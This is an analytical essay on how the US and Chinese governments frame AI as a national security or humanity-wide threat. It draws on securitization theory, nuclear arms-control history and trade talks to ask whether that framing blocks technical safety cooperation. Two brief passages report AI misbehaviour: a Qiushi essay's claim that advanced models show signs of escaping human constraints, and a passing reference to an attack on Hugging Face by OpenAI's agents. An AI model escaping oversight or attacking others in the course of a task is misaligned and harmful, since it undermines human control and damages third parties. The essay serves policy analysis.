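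Many safety rules don't require treating AI as a security issue. President Biden's 2023 order required developers of models above a certain size to report on their training and test results, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that such requirements are standard in the drug and aviation industries. They think a government would probably have to securitize AI first if it wanted to register, monitor and control every model above a certain level of capability.

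### The nation or humanity

Buzan and Wæver introduced the term macrosecuritization in 2009 for securitization on a larger scale, in which one overarching danger includes many smaller ones. For AI, the referent object (the thing to be protected) is humanity rather than a single country.

A government can protect humanity while trying to protect only its own citizens. If it made developers add safeguards against biological weapons for its citizens' sake, people in other countries would be safer too. This stops working when governments define each other as the threat. The political scientist Nathan Sears blamed great-power rivalry for most past failures to macrosecuritize a global danger, or treat it as a threat to all humanity. Buzan and Wæver thought nations were more durable referent objects (the things to be protected) than humanity because nations have clear outsiders to define themselves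 against. Humanity has no such outsiders, although AI could become one.

Humanity also has no government, so somebody has to speak for it. Hobson and Corry regard the call to secure humanity as a securitizing move in its own right, and worry that a powerful group could pass off its own interests as everyone's. An article from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy raises a similar concern about AI. It argues that American talk of existential risks from "frontier models" makes American companies both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. The article examines Beijing's language too, and treats its description of AI safety as a "global public good" as a challenge to Western dominance.

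### What American texts emphasize

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells applied these distinctions to 25 American "speech acts", including official reports, presidential orders, expert statements and news articles. The texts came from government bodies, technical and scientific organizations, CNN and *The New York Times*. The researchers labelled passages with 30 codes and counted how often each appeared. "Security" was the most common (1,367 uses), followed by "risk" (1,135), "control" (659), "militarization" (575) and "regulation" (457). "Threat" appeared 383 times and "adversary" 255.

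They also counted how often each pair of codes occurred together. The raw counts can be misleading because "risk" is about three times as common as "threat", so the table also gives each count as a percentage of all uses of the code at the top of the column.

| | Risk | Threat | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 145 (13%) | 90 (23%) | 25 (10%) |
| Control | 106 (9%) | 14 (4%) | 13 (5%) |
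| Regulation | 66 (6%) | 7 (2%) | 1 (under 1%) |
| Militarization | 27 (2%) | 11 (3%) | 18 (7%) |

The pattern is roughly what the theory predicts. Writers who discussed regulation were usually concerned with risks and almost never with an adversary. Militarization was relatively most common where writers named an adversary. "Catastrophic" occurred with "control" 41 times, more often than with "security".

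Government texts varied in emphasis with the job of the body that produced them. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, referred to China 696 times in a 2019 report. Militarization accounted for 10.67 per cent of the codes in that report and regulation for 3.34 per cent. In a 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service, militarization accounted for 43.7 per cent. In Biden's order, it accounted for only 1.60 per cent, and regulation for 20.32 per cent. Two of the 25 texts used neither threat nor risk language and belonged to ordinary politics.

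Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suspected that the president also mattered, because most of the threat-oriented documents date from Trump's first term. They found the evidence inconclusive. A 2020 order by Trump used language closer to risk than to threat.

Most of the technical and scientific texts took humanity as the referent object, the thing to be protected. Three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, warned of catastrophic or even existential risks and proposed research and international governance in response. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023 called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classed this as threat language, which seems doubtful because the signatories named no adversary and asked for nothing more.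 Some technical writers put the nation first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in 2024 of a "free world" under threat from rivals such as China.

The high count for "security" partly reflects the researchers' choice of government documents that explicitly discussed national security, technological risks or emerging threats. Raw totals also give a long report far more weight than a one-sentence statement. Two outlets cannot represent the American press, and the International Dialogues statements are not purely American because Chinese scientists took part. The texts end in 2024. According to Xiao, Trump issued an executive order and a presidential memorandum in June 2026 that place AI safety firmly within a national security framework.

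A larger difficulty is that the codes record only securitizing moves. They cannot show whether Congress or voters accepted any of them.

### What Chinese statements emphasize

In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), Jinghan Zeng applied the theory to China. Zeng argued that the central government was presenting AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public, and that this could hurt China's AI industry by making it inward-looking. The audience in this account is largely the people who have to carry out the policy, so even a one-party state has reason to persuade them, because it needs their effort.

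Chinese scholars also apply the term to the United States. Xiao wrote in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (March 2026) that Washington had first seen AI as a general-purpose technology, then as a core technology of national competition, and finally as a national security priority. Xiao cited official calls to win "the AI race" as evidence and did not apply the term to Beijing.

Xi's statements in 2026 have mostly used risk language. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI would always remain under human control. Some Chinese commentary has expressed more alarm. In February, an opinion article in China Daily, *Superintelligence development* (2026), recommended slowing down "a bit" to avoid putting society in an irreversible and perilous situation.

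*Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a stronger statement on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on the difficulties of governing AI worldwide, an author writing as Qing Yuan states that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay adds that during an "intelligence explosion", or very rapid growth in AI's abilities, AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. This is a macrosecuritizing claim, with humanity as the referent object and AI as the threat.

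Qing Yuan describes the danger in the language of threats but the response in the language of risk, and does not ask for exceptional measures. The proposed remedies are much the same as Xi's in July, plus safety red lines and room for companies to experiment. Qing Yuan says governments should begin with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, but work on these would do little about an intelligence explosion.

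In the essay, Qing Yuan also complains about securitization, accusing "certain countries" of stretching security to cover AI in general and of repeatedly imposing export controls. Qing Yuan partly blames them for the lack of cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. Beijing can, without contradiction, call AI a danger to humanity and object when Washington calls Chinese AI a danger to America, because the two claims involve different threats and different referent objects. The position is also convenient for Beijing, since only the American claim has led to restrictions on China's access to chips.

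It is unclear how much the essay matters. In the blog post *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The blogger also cautions that some readers may see it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy, and that some Chinese readers take the key phrase to mean only a "burst" of intelligence. *Qiushi*'s website republished the passage about human survival on 27 November, so the editors were evidently comfortable with it. New rules for Chinese laboratories would be better evidence that officials have accepted the claim.

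### Three statements about AI

Officials and commentators in the two countries often repeat three claims about AI, and each implies a different danger.

| Statement | What is threatened | By whom or what | Measures it would justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US must win the AI race | American power and security | China | Export controls, secrecy, a government crash programme |
| AI must stay under human control | Humanity | AI systems, or commanders who hand decisions to them | Testing, monitoring, military rules and, at the extreme, a halt to development |
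| Non-state actors must not get powerful models | Citizens and infrastructure in any country | Criminals and terrorists | Limits on releasing models, better security at laboratories, screening of DNA orders |

Talk of winning the AI race is a securitizing move when the speaker presents second place as a danger to the country's survival. If winning means only profits and jobs, it belongs to ordinary politics. Securitizing the race can lead to proposals for very large measures. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of AI with general, human-level abilities. Trump has used the race to argue for fewer rules on American companies. Deregulation is an unusual exceptional measure because it gives the government no new powers, but it does put the rivalry ahead of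 ordinary regulation.

Officials in both capitals can endorse human control because the phrase does not refer to a rival or define what people should control. Whether they mean malfunctioning models or military decisions, they mostly use the language of risk, which justifies precautions. A government could also use the phrase to justify increasing its own control over AI companies and what their models tell the public. Hobson and Corry's question about who speaks for humanity applies here, because "human control" does not specify which humans would have control.

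In warnings about non-state actors, the enemy is a third party rather than the other government. Bessent gave countering this threat as the purpose of the talks in May, and the chair's statement at the Shanghai conference in July called for cooperation against the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and transnational criminals. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that states could share this concern because they all want to preserve their monopoly on force. The United States and China may still disagree about the remedy, because a limit on open weights would hurt Chinese companies more than American ones.

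A speaker can also move from warning about non-state actors to talking about the US–China race without seeming to change the subject. Bessent did this after Shenzhen when he spoke of attackers and "dangerous" Chinese models. The attackers were still non-state actors, but the threat had become Chinese AI, which then served as a reason for an American lead.

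## Whether a national security framing rules out technical cooperation

When Bessent called Chinese models dangerous after Shenzhen, he made it harder for American engineers to justify comparing notes with the people who build them. The general worry is that a government that treats AI as a matter of national security can't cooperate with a rival, even on safety. Set out in steps, the argument is:

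1. Both governments treat AI as a national security matter.
2. Once people accept this, they regard concessions to the rival and exchanges of information with it as illegitimate.
3. Technical safety work needs such exchanges.
4. The national security framing therefore rules out separate technical cooperation.

A national security framing rules out technical cooperation only if it forbids the exchanges that safety work needs. A government could, for example, stop its laboratories from sharing model designs and still let them report accidents.

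### How far each government treats AI as a security matter

In October 2026 Trump chose the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton's role suggests a security framing, but the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, would also lead the group, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). Trump also promised that the group would consult consumers and religious organizations.

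Chinese regulators were reportedly discussing in July whether to restrict foreign access to the country's most advanced models. *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026) points out that Xi was at the same time promising to help other countries develop AI. Beijing also worries about order at home. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible. Officials who trust those methods may see little need for American help, whatever they think of the United States.

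Neither government treats everything about AI as a security matter. This helps technical cooperation less than it might seem, because the most important safety work concerns the most capable models, which both governments guard.

### Why great powers fail to protect humanity

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who died in 2023, developed the theory that best supports the argument. He asked why governments so rarely take drastic action against dangers to all of humanity. In his account, two security narratives compete when such a danger appears. In one, humanity needs protection from the danger itself, so the great powers should restrain themselves. In the other, the nation needs protection from a rival, so it should get the dangerous technology first. Because no world government can act for humanity, the choice falls to the great powers. If they fear each other more than the shared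 danger, the effort to have it treated as a security threat to all of humanity, known as macrosecuritization, fails.

Sears thought the outcome depended on the stability of the balance of power, the influence of domestic groups that promote each narrative, and leaders' own beliefs about threats. All three now seem to favour the national narrative in Washington. China is catching up, and officials and companies that want to stay ahead of it have a large say in AI policy. In September Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would only benefit China, according to the American think tank SCSP (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*

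One of Sears's main cases is the attempt to put atomic energy under international control between 1942 and 1946. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the challenge as preventing destructive uses and an arms race while sharing the benefits widely. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity. The United States would give up its bombs once the authority was working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. Either order would have left one side exposed in the meantime, and the talks failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

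Sears also studied the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban an entire class of weapon during the Cold War, which counts against a simple version of the theory. But the United States gave up little by signing, since President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969 and the country could rely on nuclear ones. The convention also had no provision for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing.

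His remaining case was AI since 2014, which he thought governments had mainly treated as a technology for national supremacy. He died before the Geneva talks, so he could not consider them or anything the two governments have done since.

By Sears's definition, macrosecuritization has failed if states do too little to reduce or neutralize the danger. Two governments could fall far short of that high standard and still do useful technical work together. Nothing in his theory rules out an AI incident channel, for example, which would be technical cooperation even though it would not make humanity safe from AI.

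### How a dangerous technology becomes permanent

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears to explain why governments have kept nuclear weapons for so long. When scientists invented the bomb, people disagreed about how great a threat it was. Many scientists and politicians called for international control, but President Harry Truman was only half persuaded and Joseph Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognized the danger, armies and alliances had come to depend on the weapons, and getting rid of them had become expensive and difficult.

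Nuclear weapons also seem to make major wars rarer but far more destructive. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, the risk is about 4 per cent over a four-year presidential term and about 63 per cent over a century. Each government can reasonably expect to benefit from deterrence and leave most of the danger to its successors. Even people who thought a nuclear war might well kill them seldom named it among their country's biggest problems.

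If AI follows the same path, limits on it will become harder to agree on as armies and companies come to depend on it. But cooperation on accidents could become easier, because governments that have given up on getting rid of a technology have good reason to make accidents with it less likely. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline 18 years after the first atomic bombs, when neither expected the other to disarm.

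### Futerman's case against Aschenbrenner

In 2024 the researcher Gideon Futerman used Sears's theory to criticize *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's series of essays urging the United States to win the race to superintelligence. Futerman counted 31 mentions of "national security" and six of "humanity". Of the seven uses of "existential", three referred to a race with China and only one clearly referred to the danger of AI itself.

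Word counts are crude evidence, but Futerman's main argument does not depend on them. Aschenbrenner believed that a lead of one or two years, but not one or two months, would give the United States time to make superintelligence safe. Futerman doubted that a government would use the time this way. To win the lead, it would have to persuade officials and the public that national survival depended on being first, and then persuade them to slow down. Secrecy would make this harder by excluding outside scientists from decisions, as happened in the 1940s to many who wanted international control of atomic energy.

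Futerman also thought the framing could provoke a war. If both countries believed superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, the one that was behind might attack before it lost the ability to defend itself.

Critics pointed out that Futerman's argument partly relied on a definition, since Sears's concept of macrosecuritization failure already includes a failure to deal with the danger. Such failures are therefore dangerous by definition, but the claim that national security framings cause them needs evidence. Futerman accepted that the wording was poor and that governments might sometimes act effectively even if macrosecuritization failed. Another critic argued that national security officials might be the only people with enough influence over a Republican administration to get anything done about AI. Futerman replied that their record was too poor to justify relying on them.

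### What the security label removes from bargaining

American and Chinese trade officials now work under an explicit security exclusion. On 13 November the Board of Trade, which China calls the trade council, held its first meeting by video and discussed reciprocal tariff cuts on about $30 billion worth of each country's goods, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of trade council* (2026). The Chinese summary does not mention a security limit, but the Office of the US Trade Representative's *Request for Comments on the Scope and Operation of a Mechanism* (2026) restricts the cuts to "non-sensitive" products and rules out any cuts that would conflict with economic or national security interests.

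The covered goods make up less than 15 per cent of American imports from China, judging by 2025, when the goods deficit alone was $202 billion. The exclusion therefore supports the claim that a security label can exclude a subject from negotiation. Tariffs are a counterexample. The same notice describes Trump's 2025 tariffs as having economic and national security grounds, but his officials then negotiated over tariffs with China in five cities before the presidents made a deal in South Korea. The administration has also licensed H200 chips for sale to China in return for a share of the revenue.

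Companies can lobby over which goods count as sensitive. USTR asked them which Chinese products should be treated as non-sensitive because they raised "few, if any" concerns about security or supply chains. The law firm Skadden (2026) advised importers to gather their evidence quickly because the deadline for submitting it was 10 July. If an importer can successfully argue for taking a product off the security list, the security label has not removed that product from ordinary politics.

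Chinese officials object to how Washington uses the national security label. In July Xi warned against "overstretching the national security concept", which Thorbecke connects to the fear that AI safety could become another pretext for containing China. Lim (2026) reports in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that the foreign ministry reacted sharply in September to an essay by Amodei that described AI as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes. Chinese state media called proposals to slow AI a "Cold War playbook". Experts quoted by Chen (2026) in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* argued that even the winner of a race would face AI's dangers.

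Fear of containment could discourage Chinese laboratories from sharing safety findings. Suppose a laboratory found that its model could help someone design a pathogen. If it told the Americans, officials in Washington might use the finding to justify tighter chip controls, so the laboratory would have a good reason to keep quiet even if its engineers wanted help. American officials could promise not to use safety reports in export-control decisions. This would address the problem better than describing the talks in different terms, but Beijing would have trouble checking whether they kept the promise.

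### Cooperation between nuclear rivals

Nuclear weapons were central to American and Soviet national security, yet the two countries cooperated on them while preparing for war with each other. In June 1963 they agreed to set up the hotline, a teleprinter link that let their leaders exchange written messages. They encrypted the messages with equipment that anyone could buy, so neither had to reveal its secret encryption methods.

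In August they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had failed to agree on a ban on underground tests, largely because they disagreed about inspections. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year to check suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union suspected that inspectors would spy and would allow no more than three. The treaty needed no inspectors because it left out underground tests, and each country could detect the other's tests above ground from a distance. The security framing thus reduced what they could agree on, and both countries later carried out hundreds of underground tests.

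Later agreements required more openness. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accident or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war, which is close to what Washington and Beijing now want for AI. In 1988 American scientists measured the power of a Soviet nuclear explosion at the test site in Kazakhstan, and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada. Both governments were willing to give an enemy this information about their weapons to settle a dispute over how to verify a limit on the size of underground tests.

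After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure and dismantle many Soviet weapons, and American and Russian specialists worked together to protect nuclear material from theft. Russia ended most of that joint work at the end of 2014, after its annexation of Crimea had ruined relations with Washington. Even successful technical cooperation can end when a rivalry gets worse, as this did while the danger of theft remained.

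McGuire does not think the 1963 agreements tell us much about China. In his view, the Cuban Missile Crisis gave American and Soviet leaders a sense of shared responsibility, and Chinese leaders have had no similar reason to develop one. He adds that nuclear talks had produced nothing of substance before the crisis. That is a little too strong, because both countries had signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, which banned nuclear explosions in Antarctica and let members inspect each other's stations, although neither country had any weapons there to give up.

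The November 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons is harder to dismiss, because China made it without having gone through such a crisis. McGuire calls the statement sensible but thinks nuclear weapons are probably "a class of one", the only military capability for which both countries would give up the advantages of AI. According to Bessent, the presidents agreed at the Shenzhen meeting that humans should take part in military decisions generally. This would prove McGuire wrong if China confirmed it, but so far China has not. The 2024 statement did not call for any technical work, so it shows that the two governments can agree on a principle in a highly securitized field, but not that their engineers can cooperate there.

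### Safety work that needs few secrets

Only some safety work needs sensitive exchanges. The hotline needed compatible machines and agreed procedures, and an AI incident channel would need much the same. Other exchanges do not need government approval. According to Thorbecke, Chinese and Western groups have held about a dozen unofficial discussions of AI safety since 2023.

Published research also crosses borders. The research group Concordia AI's monthly count of Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced AI grew by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. American laboratories can read these papers without asking Beijing for anything. Publication is useful for sharing general methods, but a laboratory that finds a dangerous ability in its newest model is unlikely to publish the details.

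The argument that a national security framing rules out technical cooperation is much more convincing for verified limits on AI development than for warnings or general research. Neither government could check a cap on training from a distance, so verification would probably require inspectors or monitoring equipment inside data centres. Officials who regard those data centres as national security assets would resist this.

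### Security as a reason to sign

Leaders can also use a security framing to win support for a deal that domestic groups would otherwise block. In *Side-payments versus security cards*, Friman (1993) compared compensating such groups with side payments to redefining the issue so that opposing the deal looks like a threat to national security. Friman found that the choice may depend on how much people resist the idea of compensation and how serious the external threat is.

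President Carter promised at the Bonn summit to lift controls on oil prices. Higher prices were unpopular, so he justified the decision as a way to make the country more secure. In 1962, when President Kennedy wanted authority from Congress to negotiate lower tariffs, he combined the security argument with a concession to one industry. The security argument won over most sectors. The cotton textile industry was one of the few that remained opposed, and Kennedy gained its support by negotiating separate limits on foreign exports.

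The argument can backfire if leaders name the wrong threat. In 1946 the Truman administration needed Congress to approve a large loan to Britain. Officials first warned that the world might split into rival economic blocs, an argument that had worked for the Bretton Woods agreements on international finance. They were slower to invoke the Soviet threat. Friman suggests they worried about public fears of a new war, which Winston Churchill had stirred up with his Iron Curtain speech that March.

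All three presidents were seeking support for economic policies or for deals that mainly involved friendly countries. A president would struggle to win Congress's support for an AI agreement with China by arguing that China was dangerous. He would need to emphasize another danger, such as a war started by a malfunction or, as Bessent did in May, terrorists with powerful models.

A security argument may work better than a side payment on the people most likely to block an AI agreement. A senator who thinks the deal would endanger the country will probably not change his mind in return for more soybean exports, but might if intelligence officials told him that refusing was more dangerous. Friman, borrowing an example from the political scientist Robert Jervis, adds that it is easier to persuade people there is a fire when they can see smoke. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents gave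 officials some visible evidence of danger to cite.

### How framing changes the terms of a deal

The earlier package of an AI safety accord and tariff relief shows how a security framing can give a government grounds to refuse to trade an item, demand more in return for it, or make an unusual concession. As before, the accord is worth +6 to the United States and −2 to China, and full tariff relief is worth −3 to the United States and +5 to China. These figures and the others in the table are illustrative.

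| Effect of the framing | United States | China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 − 3 = +3 | −2 + 5 = +3 | both sign |
| Security exclusions leave only a quarter of the tariff relief | 6 − 0.75 = +5.25 | −2 + 1.25 = −0.75 | China refuses |
| A deal with a rival costs the president 4 in political support | 6 − 3 − 4 = −1 | −2 + 5 = +3 | US refuses |
| The political cost remains, but the president presents AI accidents as a threat to Americans, raising the accord's value to 10 | 10 − 3 − 4 = +3 | −2 + 5 = +3 | both sign |

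If American officials classify goods that account for 60 per cent or more of the tariff relief's value as sensitive, the remaining relief is too small for China to agree to sign the accord, even though nobody has objected to the accord itself. This could happen unintentionally, because the officials who classify the goods may have nothing to do with AI.

The same reasoning applies to a measure that needs no exchange. Suppose an alert system is worth 2 to each government. Both would still sign if dealing with the rival did each of them political damage of 1, but both would refuse if the damage were 3. Modest measures bring less benefit to offset the damage, but they also attract less attention, so the damage is probably smaller.

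Raising the accord's value from 6 to 10 works only if people believe the president. It can also backfire later. Voters who have learned to see AI accidents as a threat to their lives may demand more protection than the accord gives them, and a single false alarm from China could turn them against the accord.

### Whether the framing or the rivalry does the damage

Washington and Beijing might refuse to share test results because their officials describe AI as a security matter. They might also refuse because each expects the other to exploit the results, in which case the security language only reflects a conflict that would exist anyway. If the language causes the refusal, leaders could make sharing more likely by changing how they talk about AI.

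Relations between allies suggest that the rivalry between the United States and China hinders technical cooperation more than a national security framing does. The United States shares secret intelligence with Britain, though both treat the material as vital to national security. That status restricts who may see the material, but does not stop governments that trust each other from sharing it.

The history of the US–China talks does not fit the framing explanation well either. President Biden's 2023 order on AI mostly used the language of regulation, and the Geneva meeting that followed produced no agreement. In June 2026, according to Xiao, Trump framed AI safety firmly as a national security issue. Three months later, the two countries agreed to set up an incident channel. But two meetings are far too few to settle the matter.

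A framing can affect policy even when it is wrong. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and their warnings helped to justify an American build-up even though the Soviet Union was behind. Futerman cites this case and the Manhattan Project, which continued after Germany's atomic programme had failed, as evidence that governments can race without a real competitor. But the rivalry with Moscow was real, so the missile gap shows only that leaders can make an existing rivalry worse.

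Another possible obstacle is the state system itself, rather than security language or the particular rivals. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) use the cases of nuclear weapons and climate change to argue that policymakers in a world of separate states tend to "eternalize" global threats, which seems to mean coming to accept them as permanent. Governments have mostly handled climate change as ordinary politics, and their efforts have still fallen short. If the state system is the obstacle, softer language about AI would not be enough to produce strong limits.

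The Board of Trade could provide better evidence. Its officials have to sort goods into sensitive and non-sensitive, and some will fall close to the line. If two products have almost the same military value but lobbying puts only one on the sensitive list, any difference in how negotiators treat them must come largely from the label. Researchers could also measure the framing's effect on the public by describing the same AI agreement to two randomly chosen groups and comparing their support. One group would hear it described as a national security measure, the other as a way to prevent accidents. Historians would need internal records to learn whether officials refused an exchange because they feared helping the rival or looking weak at home.

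### Security in humanity's name

Sears hoped that governments could learn to protect humanity instead of the nation. Hobson and Corry doubt that security theory can simply be extended from one to the other. The modern idea of security developed around sovereign states, so governments that apply it to the whole planet may still think in terms of armies, emergencies and enemies. They may also obscure how some people create far more of the danger than others, or are far more exposed to it.

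Hobson and Corry point out that governments have often used violence in the name of humanity and civilization. They worry that a "global security elite" would decide what humanity needed, from within the existing international hierarchy. An American–Chinese agreement to restrict powerful models everywhere could raise this concern. Washington and Beijing might sincerely want to prevent a catastrophe, but they have the best models and would also be keeping other countries from catching up. Pakistan's complaint at the Security Council in September suggests how other countries might react.

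American and Chinese officials could join a more limited agreement, such as an incident channel, to protect their own countries, without having to claim to speak for everyone.
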